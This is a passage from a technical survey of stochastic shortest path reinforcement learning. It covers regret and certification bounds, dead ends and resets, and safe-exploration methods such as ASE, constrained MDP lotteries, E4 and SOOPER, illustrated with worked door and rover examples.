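The result in the OPSRL-SSP row holds only if the gap in its proof can be repaired. For Bernstein-SSP, the table here uses the lower-order term from the original theorem, which has one more factor of $S$ than the term listed in the comparison table in *OPSRL-SSP*.

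For large $K$, the upper and lower bounds therefore match up to constants and logarithms. But EB-SSP's leading term exceeds its lower-order term only after $S^3A$ episodes, which is 16,000 in the ten-state example and 10 billion with 1,000 states and 10 actions. Until then, the guarantee is of order $B_\star S^2A$, while the lower bound is still $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$. The two differ by a factor of $S$ at $K = SA$, where the lower bound starts to apply.

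The lower bound does not show whether the early cost has to grow with the number of transition probabilities, about $S^2A$, or only with the number of state-action pairs, $SA$. For an agent that could be damaged in its first few hundred episodes, this gap matters more than the optimal leading term.

### Zero-cost steps and the length of the task

When some steps have zero cost and the agent has no estimate of $T_\star$, the best bound Tarbouriech and colleagues could prove for EB-SSP has an extra term that contains $T_\star$. *Reaching Goals is Hard* (Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2022) showed that some dependence on $T_\star$ is unavoidable in this case.

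Suppose one action reaches the goal at a cost of 1, and the other, waiting, is free and does nothing. An agent with finite regret must eventually take the first action in every episode. Let $n$ be a number of waits that it rarely exceeds over all $K$ episodes. Now suppose instead that waiting leads, with probability $1/n$, to a second state from which reaching the goal costs only 0.5. With probability at least 1/4, none of $n$ waits reaches that state. The agent then behaves as before, incurring a cost of 1 per episode, and its regret is $K/2$.

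For large $K$, this would violate a bound that doesn't depend on $T_\star$, but it need not violate one that does, because the best policy in the changed problem takes about $n$ steps. The argument doesn't exclude a dependence on $T_\star$ that is only logarithmic.

### What it takes to certify a policy

Regret measures the excess cost an agent incurs while it learns. A designer may instead want one fixed policy to install on a thousand robots, with a guarantee that its expected cost from every state is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. The sample complexity is the number of transitions an agent needs to observe to return such a policy with probability $1-\delta$. In the easiest setting, the agent has a generative model, which is a simulator it can query for any state and action without traveling there.

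In fixed-horizon problems, low regret is enough to obtain a good policy: the designer picks one of the policies used so far at random. In an SSP, possibly none of those policies is proper. Tarbouriech and colleagues gave the first algorithm for the task in 2021, with a sample complexity of order

$$\frac{B_\star^3\,\Gamma SA}{c_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of possible next states for any action. They conjectured that the dependence on $c_{\min}$ was necessary. Chen and colleagues proved it, with a lower bound of order $SAB_\star^3/(c_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$ and an algorithm that matches it without the factor $\Gamma$.

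An example with two actions shows where $c_{\min}$ comes from. The fast action costs 1 per step and succeeds with probability 0.5, while the slow one costs 0.001 per step and succeeds with probability about 0.0005. Each has an expected total cost of about 2. To tell whether the slow action is better by 0.1, the agent has to know its success probability to within 5%, which takes about 400 observed successes. At 0.0005 successes per try, that is 800,000 samples, which matches $B_\star^3/(c_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$. The fast action needs only about 400 samples.

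The agent has to collect these samples even if the fast action is best, because it can't recommend the fast action until it has ruled out the slow one. So the sample complexity depends on $B_\star/c_{\min}$, which is 2,000 here, even when the best policy takes only 2 steps. If there are many slow actions, the agent has to rule out each of them, which gives the factor $SA$.

Yet the same 800,000 samples add almost nothing to regret. An agent that collected them by acting would incur a cost of 0.001 for each, or 800 in total, and would complete about 400 episodes. That is a cost of 2 per episode, the same as with the fast action. Regret counts cost, and slow actions take many samples to evaluate because each step costs so little.

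The smallest cost also limits how an agent can prove that a policy is proper. The argument for known pairs works if $\eta V \le c_{\min}$, where $\eta$ is the largest total error in the estimated transition probabilities of any state-action pair and $V$ is the policy's largest predicted cost. When $c_{\min} = 0$, no positive error is small enough to meet this condition. Tarbouriech and colleagues give the condition as $\eta V \le 2c_{\min}$, which is slightly too weak. If the estimated model lets the door open by itself with probability $q$, then "always wait" has $\eta = 2q$ and $V = 0.1/q$, so it meets their condition with equality but is still improper.

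### When waiting costs nothing

Certification can be impossible when some steps have zero cost. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example that has two states. In the first state, the action "pay" reaches the goal at a cost of 0.5, and the action "wait" has zero cost and leaves the agent in place. In the second state, every action reaches the goal at a cost of 1.

Suppose the agent samples "wait" $n$ times and nothing happens. Two other problems fit these data reasonably well:

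- Waiting reaches the goal with probability $1/n$. Then it costs nothing in total, and paying is 0.5 too expensive.
- Waiting leads to the second state with probability $1/n$. Then it costs 1 in total, and paying is 0.5 cheaper.

In either problem, there is about a 37% chance that $n$ samples reveal nothing. Any action the agent recommends is 0.5 worse than the best action in one of the two problems. A larger $n$ doesn't help, because the hidden probability can always be smaller. So no finite number of samples is enough, even with a generative model. This holds even though the paper's definition of success would accept waiting forever as a correct answer in the original problem. Fixed-horizon and discounted problems are always learnable in this sense, so SSPs are strictly harder.

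Regret bounds still hold here because they may depend on quantities the agent doesn't know. Suppose waiting reaches the goal once in 10 million tries, and the agent plays 1,000 episodes. It may never discover this and incur a cost of 0.5 in every episode, for a regret of 500. EB-SSP's bound contains a term of order $T_\star/K$, which is 10,000 in this case, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful. Unlike an agent that only minimizes regret, one that certifies a policy must declare that it has finished learning, and for that it needs to know how rare the unseen event could be.

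A known upper limit $\bar T$ on $T_\star$ supplies this knowledge. If $\bar T = 1{,}000$, waiting can be the best policy only if it succeeds with probability at least 0.001. After 3,000 waits without any change, the agent can recommend paying with 95% confidence. In general, $\bar T$ replaces $B_\star/c_{\min}$ in the sample complexity if $\bar T$ is smaller.

If no such limit is known, the designer can settle for a policy about as good as the best one that reaches the goal in at most $T$ expected steps from every state. Chen and colleagues' algorithm either finds such a policy or reports that no policy meets the limit $T$. It plans over a fixed number of steps, with a terminal cost if the agent has not reached the goal by the end, and the agent repeats the finished plan until it does. If the plan's expected cost, including the terminal cost, is a small fraction of the terminal cost, each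 repetition is likely to reach the goal.

### Learning without samples on demand

A real robot can't query arbitrary states. It has to get there first, and some states may be very hard to reach. For agents that learn only from episodes, Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

$$\frac{A^{\min\{\lfloor B_\star\rfloor,\,S-3\}}}{\varepsilon}$$

samples, even if the designer asks for a good policy only from the initial state. With 4 actions, $B_\star = 20$ and at least 23 states, this is about $10^{13}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Positive costs don't help.

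The 20-state corridor from the second section, which takes about 2.1 million steps when the agent acts at random, shows why. Suppose one episode in 10 million enters the corridor and each step costs 1. Acting at random there then adds about 0.21 to the expected cost per episode. The agent must therefore enter the corridor at least once before it can certify a policy to within 0.1, and that takes 10 million episodes on average.

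An agent that can keep learning avoids this difficulty. If it enters the corridor, it remembers which actions sent it back and gets out after at most 230 steps, so its regret hardly changes. The exponential cost arises only for a policy that must be fixed in advance, including in states the agent has never visited.

Certification becomes feasible again if every state has an emergency action, such as calling a technician, that reaches the goal at a fixed cost $J$. With $J = 100$, an agent in an unfamiliar corridor incurs a further cost of at most 100 once it decides to call. The lower bound is then the generative-model bound plus $J/\varepsilon$.

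The difficulty is deciding when to call, since an optimistic agent always expects to reach the goal for less than $J$. Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore makes the agent call whenever a visit count doubles or an episode exceeds a time limit. It runs each candidate policy for a batch of episodes, and returns the policy only if the average cost is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above the prediction. For positive costs, the number of samples is of order

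$$\frac{B_\star^3SA}{c_{\min}\varepsilon^2} + \frac{B_\star J^4S^2A^2}{c_{\min}^3\,\varepsilon}.$$

The first term matches the lower bound for an agent without prior knowledge of $T_\star$. The second term is probably far from optimal, and its factor $J^4$ alone is 100 million when $J = 100$.

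## What does a bound on total cost leave unprotected?

Consider a task with 10 states, 4 actions and $B_\star = 10$, which an agent attempts 1,000 times. The best policy has an expected total cost of at most 10,000. The strongest regret bounds add $B_\star\sqrt{SAK} = 2{,}000$ and $B_\star S^2A = 4{,}000$, before constants and logarithms. These bounds hardly restrict when the agent incurs the excess cost.

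An agent satisfies the bound if it exceeds the optimal cost by 6 in every episode, but also if it exceeds it by 4,000 in the first episode and by 2 in each later one. For $K = 1$ the bound is about 4,060, so it limits the first episode's cost only to roughly 400 times the optimal cost. Suppose cost measures energy, and a robot starts each episode with a battery that holds 1,000 units. The robot never runs out if its excess is spread evenly over the episodes, but if most of the excess falls in the first episode, the battery is empty long before the robot reaches the goal.

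Rare but severe events are also hard to express in this framework because the theorems assume that each step costs between 0 and 1. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary step, the designer has to give the crash a cost of 1 and the ordinary step a cost of 0.001. A task of ten ordinary steps then has an optimal cost of 0.01. But EB-SSP's input $B$ must be at least 1, so the lower-order term is still $S^2A = 400$, which equals the cost of 400 crashes.

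### Dead ends and resets

The regret bounds for SSPs don't cover crashes the agent can't recover from, because they assume that it can reach the goal from every state. This assumption fails if the jammed door has a third action, "force", which costs 1 and opens the door with probability 0.5. Otherwise it breaks the lock, and after that no action opens the door.

An optimistic agent is likely to force the door early on. EB-SSP, for example, plans as if an untried action led straight to the goal, so forcing appears to cost at most 1, while trying costs 5. The first attempt breaks the lock with probability 0.5, and the agent's total cost is then infinite. Replanning doesn't help, because no plan can get the agent through the door.

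Tarbouriech and colleagues give a variant of UC-SSP for environments with dead ends. Ordinary value iteration fails there because the predicted cost at a dead end rises without limit. The variant caps every predicted cost at $J$. It assumes that the agent can return to the initial state at any time at a cost of $J$, and that $J$ is at least the optimal cost from that state. The regret bound is the same as for UC-SSP, with $J$ in place of the SSP-diameter $D$, which is infinite when there are dead ends.

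Suppose a reset at the door costs $J = 20$, the price of a new lock. An agent that always forces the door has an expected total cost of $V = 1 + 0.5\,(20 + V)$, which gives $V = 22$. Trying costs 5, so the agent needs to break only a few locks to learn which action is better.

The reset gives a catastrophe a finite cost, and the regret bound may allow for many resets. Its lower-order term is $S^2AJ^2$ when the largest step cost is 1. With 10 states, 4 actions and $J = 100$, this is 4 million, the cost of 40,000 resets. That may be acceptable for a robot arm that a technician can lift back onto its stand, but a rover at the bottom of a crater on Mars cannot be reset.

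### Exploring only where the agent can return

If some mistakes are irreversible, the agent has to avoid them from the start. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return home. A policy is safe at level 0.98 if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least 0.98. This probability averages over chance and over the agent's beliefs about the environment.

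The agent must choose one return policy that works well enough across all the environments it considers possible. Suppose the way home is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong turn is fatal. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of getting home.

Planning with an average of the possible environments can also mislead the agent. Suppose a gate on the way home either opens at every push or never opens, and both are equally likely. In the average model, each push works half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to get through, but its true chance is 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to show that a safety check based on the average model is not enough.

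They also prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm checks a stricter condition that it can compute efficiently. It does use the average model $\bar P$, but charges a penalty for each uncertain move:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the agent's beliefs about $P$. The sum of these penalties along the way makes the estimated chance of getting home lower than the true one, or at most equal to it.

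If a gate has a 0.8 probability of being one that always opens and a 0.2 probability of being one that never opens, the penalty for each push is $2 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.2 = 0.32$. In the average model the agent needs 1.25 pushes, so the total penalty is 0.4. The algorithm therefore estimates a 60% chance of getting home, when the true chance is 80%. Its estimate of the risk is twice the true value, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary.

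The algorithm first computes the best return policy, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the safety condition, and repeats both calculations after every step. Moldovan and Abbeel tested it in a simulation of a rover on 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) in 15,000 steps.

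| Required safety level | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that checked safety at level 0.98 but used the average model without penalties did equally badly. At level 1 it could not explore safely at all. These results come from one patch of terrain, but in randomly generated grids, too, agents with the safety requirement uncovered more of the map.

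The method depends on the agent being able to learn about a move before making it. The rover starts with satellite measurements of the terrain, measures nearby heights from a distance, and knows which slopes it can climb. The agent at the door has no comparable information. If it knows only that "force" is an action, its beliefs about forcing come entirely from the designer.

The safety level also applies separately to each new plan, so the risk can build up. If an agent takes a 2% risk of getting stuck each time, over 50 separate occasions it has a 64% chance of getting stuck.

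### Learning about a dangerous action from a harmless one

In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) aim for a guarantee that covers the whole run, however long it lasts. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a wire a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers.

The agent knows in advance which actions are immediately dangerous, but not which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every option is dangerous. For instance, a walker who loses balance has not fallen yet but no longer has a safe move.

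The designer supplies a set of analogies. For any two state-action pairs, the analogies specify which outcomes correspond and give an upper bound $\Delta$ on the total difference between the corresponding probabilities. If the agent has practised one action until it knows the outcome probabilities to within 0.001, and $\Delta = 0.002$ between that action and an untried one, then it knows the untried action's probabilities to within 0.003.

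The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), starts with a set of state-action pairs that the designer guarantees are safe. It computes an optimistic policy for the task, which the agent follows if every pair the policy might visit is in the safe set. Otherwise, the agent takes safe actions whose results could show that the next step of the optimistic policy is also safe. ASE adds a new pair to the safe set only after establishing a way back.

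To establish a way back, the agent must know every possible outcome of an action, including rare ones. No number of trials rules out an outcome whose probability could be arbitrarily small, which is also why an agent can't certify a policy when waiting is free. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume the agent knows a lower limit $\tau$ on all non-zero transition probabilities. If $\tau = 0.01$, then 299 trials without a given outcome rule it out with 95% confidence. Each action on the way back also needs an analogue inside the current safe set with $\Delta$ at most $\tau/4$, or 0.0025 here. Without suitable analogues, the safe set may stop growing before it contains the best route.

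Under these assumptions, they prove that with high probability the agent never takes a dangerous action. They also prove that the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy is at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

ASE never reached a dangerous state in either of its two test environments, a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and a simple platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces. The table gives the average number of dangerous states reached by three algorithms that also used the analogies but had no safety checks.

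| Algorithm | Grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE (optimism with confidence sets) | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Mostly greedy, with occasional random actions | 915 | 768 |

ASE also took far fewer suboptimal steps than versions of R-max and the mostly greedy method restricted to the safe set, because it explored only what the optimistic route required.

These experiments do not test what happens when an analogy is wrong. In the platform game, two states count as analogous only if they have the same type of surface. If a designer declared ice analogous to concrete, the agent would be overconfident when it stepped onto ice, and more practice on concrete would increase that confidence.

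### Limits on the harm in each episode

In many tasks, harm is acceptable up to a limit. Regret is poorly suited to enforcing such a limit because it combines delay, energy and damage into one number. A constrained Markov decision process measures harm separately by giving each step a safety cost in addition to its ordinary cost or reward. The agent must do its task as well as possible while keeping the expected total safety cost within the limit.

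A limit on expected total harm still allows very harmful episodes. If the limit is 1 per episode, a policy may cause no harm in 99 out of 100 episodes and harm of 100 in the remaining one.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot guarantee even this limit from the first step. Suppose there are two unmarked levers beside the door, one that opens it and one that destroys the lock. If the agent pulls a lever, it pulls the left one first with some probability $q$. It therefore destroys the lock with probability $q$ if the left lever is the bad one, and with probability $1-q$ if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is 0.5 or more. The agent can avoid the risk by pulling neither lever, but then it never gets through the door.

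A policy that the designer knows to be safe removes this obstacle. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Li, Shu and colleagues use such a policy to keep every executed policy within the budget. They study fixed-horizon tasks with several rewards to balance, but the safety mechanism is the same for a single reward.

Before each episode, the agent computes a new policy using optimistic estimates of the rewards. It also computes a pessimistic bound $U$ on the expected safety cost of that policy. If $U$ exceeds the budget $b$, the agent draws lots. It follows the safe policy, whose expected safety cost is $g < b$, with probability

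$$\psi = \frac{U - b}{U - g},$$

and otherwise follows the new policy. The expected safety cost of this lottery is at most $\psi g + (1-\psi)U = b$.

Suppose episodes last 30 steps, the safety cost is at most 1 per step, $b = 1$ and $g = 0.2$. At the start the agent knows nothing, so $U = 30$ and it follows the safe policy with probability 0.97. This probability falls to 0.71 when data have reduced $U$ to 3, and to zero once $U$ is within the budget.

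Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every executed policy satisfies the constraint, which they call zero constraint violation. They also prove that the final policy's distance from the optimum shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ episodes. However, the constraint holds for the lottery as a whole. When $U = 3$, the agent follows the new policy in 29% of episodes, and the expected safety cost in those episodes may be as high as 3, three times the budget.

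The agent can learn much more slowly when the safe policy only just meets the budget, because the margin between $b$ and $g$ is then small. The main term of the bound contains a factor of $1/(b-g)^2$, so halving the margin can require 16 times as many episodes for the same guaranteed accuracy.

If the agent knows the safe policy but not its safety cost, it first repeats that policy to measure the cost. In the example, with a million episodes in total and a failure probability of 0.05, this phase can last about 205,000 episodes, all of them safe.

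If the agent doesn't know any safe policy, it has to find one by trial and error, and the theorem then guarantees only that the total violation stays below a constant that does not grow with $T$. That constant can still be very large. For 10 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 30 and a largest possible margin of 0.8, the search can take on the order of 500 million episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and each episode can exceed the budget. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how far these figures overstate the need in practice.

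### Turning back before the budget runs out

An agent can choose its policy at random before the episode, or it can start exploring and adjust its behavior as its safety cost accumulates.

*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) applies this idea to an agent that acts continuously, without episodes. E⁴ treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough. In known states, the agent follows a near-optimal policy if it has one, and otherwise heads for an unknown state. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least there.

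While the agent is in unknown states, it keeps computing the cost of escaping, assuming that every step has the maximum safety cost and that the transitions are the worst it considers possible. It turns back when the cost already incurred plus the cost of escape comes within one step's cost of the budget. For example, if the budget for unknown states is 20, each step costs 1 and the worst-case escape takes 3 steps on average, the agent can explore for 16 steps before it turns back (ignoring discounting).

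After each excursion, the agent stays among known states for a long stretch, following a policy with a low safety cost. Without this stretch, several excursions could each stay within the budget but together exceed it.

Bossens and Bishop prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted safety cost stays within the budget throughout learning, and that the agent finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. Their assumptions are demanding:

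- The agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time, so there are no dead ends.
- It knows the maximum safety cost of a step.
- For actions that it has hardly tried, it has a set of transition models that contains the true one, yet is narrow enough to guarantee a quick escape in the worst case.
- It starts with some known states and a policy with a low safety cost within them.

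Before an agent has tried an action, only prior knowledge can narrow the set of models it considers possible for that action. In the door example, if the agent considers it possible that "force" will break the lock, it has no escape in the worst case, and the condition fails.

The time bound is polynomial but very large, because the number of visits needed to make a state known grows with the fourth power of several quantities. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.98, rewards and safety costs of at most 1, and an accuracy of 1, that number is about $10^{20}$, ignoring constant factors.

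*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, from January 2026, applies a similar rule to robots with continuous states and actions. Its algorithm, SOOPER, is the one described earlier that switches to a known safe policy when the budget is at risk. Designers train this cautious policy in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action $a$, the agent checks whether

$$\text{safety cost so far} + \gamma^t\, Q(s,a) < d,$$

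where $d$ is the budget and $\gamma^t$ the discount at step $t$. $Q(s,a)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the safety cost if the agent takes $a$ and then follows the cautious policy. To make it pessimistic, SOOPER adds a penalty wherever its learned model is uncertain.

When the agent practises in the learned model, a simulated run ends as soon as the check fails. The run then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would earn from there on. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid switching to the cautious policy whenever it can safely do better.

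The paper proves that, with high probability, every episode's expected cost stays within the budget, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof requires Gaussian noise, smooth dynamics with known limits on their complexity, and a cautious policy that is safe in every model the agent initially considers possible.

In five simulated control tasks, the agent learned in an environment that differed from the model the designers had used for training. SOOPER stayed within the safety budget in all five, and its rewards matched or exceeded those of every other method that did so. In another test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled the reward of its initial policy, and its average safety cost stayed within the budget throughout.

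This is the strongest practical evidence for any of the constrained methods discussed here, because the car learned on real hardware. But the experiments measure uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ. Those predictions can all be wrong in the same way, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments.

### A spending limit for a task without a deadline

E⁴ and SOOPER limit the discounted total of harm, which doesn't cap the total harm in an SSP. Harm that never stops has a finite discounted total, like the cost of waiting forever at the door, so it can stay within the budget. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fixed horizon, but an agent can satisfy their constraint by standing still until time runs out, whereas a safe policy in an SSP must also reach the goal.

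The switching rule itself doesn't need a discount. Suppose the agent at the jammed door can call a technician, who always opens it for a fixed cost of 20, and the designer wants no episode to cost more than 30. The agent may then try up to ten times and must call if all ten fail. Its cost never exceeds 30, even in the first episode and with completely wrong estimates.

This limit increases the average cost. After $n$ permitted tries, the agent still needs the technician with probability $0.8^n$, so its expected cost is $5 + 15 \cdot 0.8^n$. For ten tries this is 6.6, compared with 5 for an agent without a limit. The difference of 1.6 persists in every episode, because an unlucky run can exhaust the budget even if the agent knows all the probabilities. The agent's regret against the unconstrained optimum therefore grows linearly. A limit of 50 allows 30 tries and gives an expected cost of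 5.02, while a limit of 20 allows no tries at all.

The comparison should therefore be with the best policy that respects the limit, as in constrained problems. This example is unusually easy because the technician's price is fixed. If the fallback were an ordinary policy with an expected cost of 20, the same rule would limit only the expected cost of an episode, and some would cost more than 30.

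### Optimism about the goal and pessimism about harm

Optimism gets an SSP agent to the goal. If the agent at the door were pessimistic about success, it would plan with the lowest success probability that its data allow. After three failures in three tries, this probability is zero, so the agent would call the technician in every later episode, at a cost of 20 each time instead of an average of 5. Even after one success in four tries, the 95% lower bound on the success probability is only 0.013, so the predicted cost of trying would be nearly 80 and the agent would still call the technician.

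Without the technician, this agent would have no acceptable plan. An optimistic agent keeps trying, and if every state has a route to the goal, the regret bounds limit the cost of doing so.

The case for pessimism is equally strong if an action can do permanent damage, as "force" can. An optimistic agent tends to try unfamiliar actions, so it may break the lock before it has any evidence that "force" is harmful.

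The constrained methods use both optimism and pessimism, but for different quantities. Li and colleagues estimate rewards optimistically and safety costs pessimistically. ASE plans an optimistic route but lets the agent follow only the parts it has shown to be safe. At the door with a technician, the agent can be optimistic about trying as long as it keeps 20 in reserve.

This combination can still stop the agent from learning. At the start, uncertainty may make even the best policy look too harmful, so the agent never follows it or collects the data that would show it is safe. SOOPER therefore rewards the agent for visiting uncertain parts of the environment, even where it expects little reward for the task. As data accumulate, the pessimistic estimates fall and more policies pass the safety check. Earlier methods often explored for safety first and turned to the task afterwards. *Safe Exploration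 via Policy Priors* criticises this approach because performance can be arbitrarily poor during the first stage.

Extra exploration helps only if the agent can approach the uncertain action gradually. It can't do that with the two unmarked levers, because the pull that would reveal the right lever might also destroy the lock. An optimistic agent pulls one of them, and a pessimistic agent never gets through. More computation or a tighter confidence set would change neither outcome. The agent needs information from another source, such as a view of the mechanism, a similar pair of levers on a door that doesn't matter, or a person who knows which one to pull.
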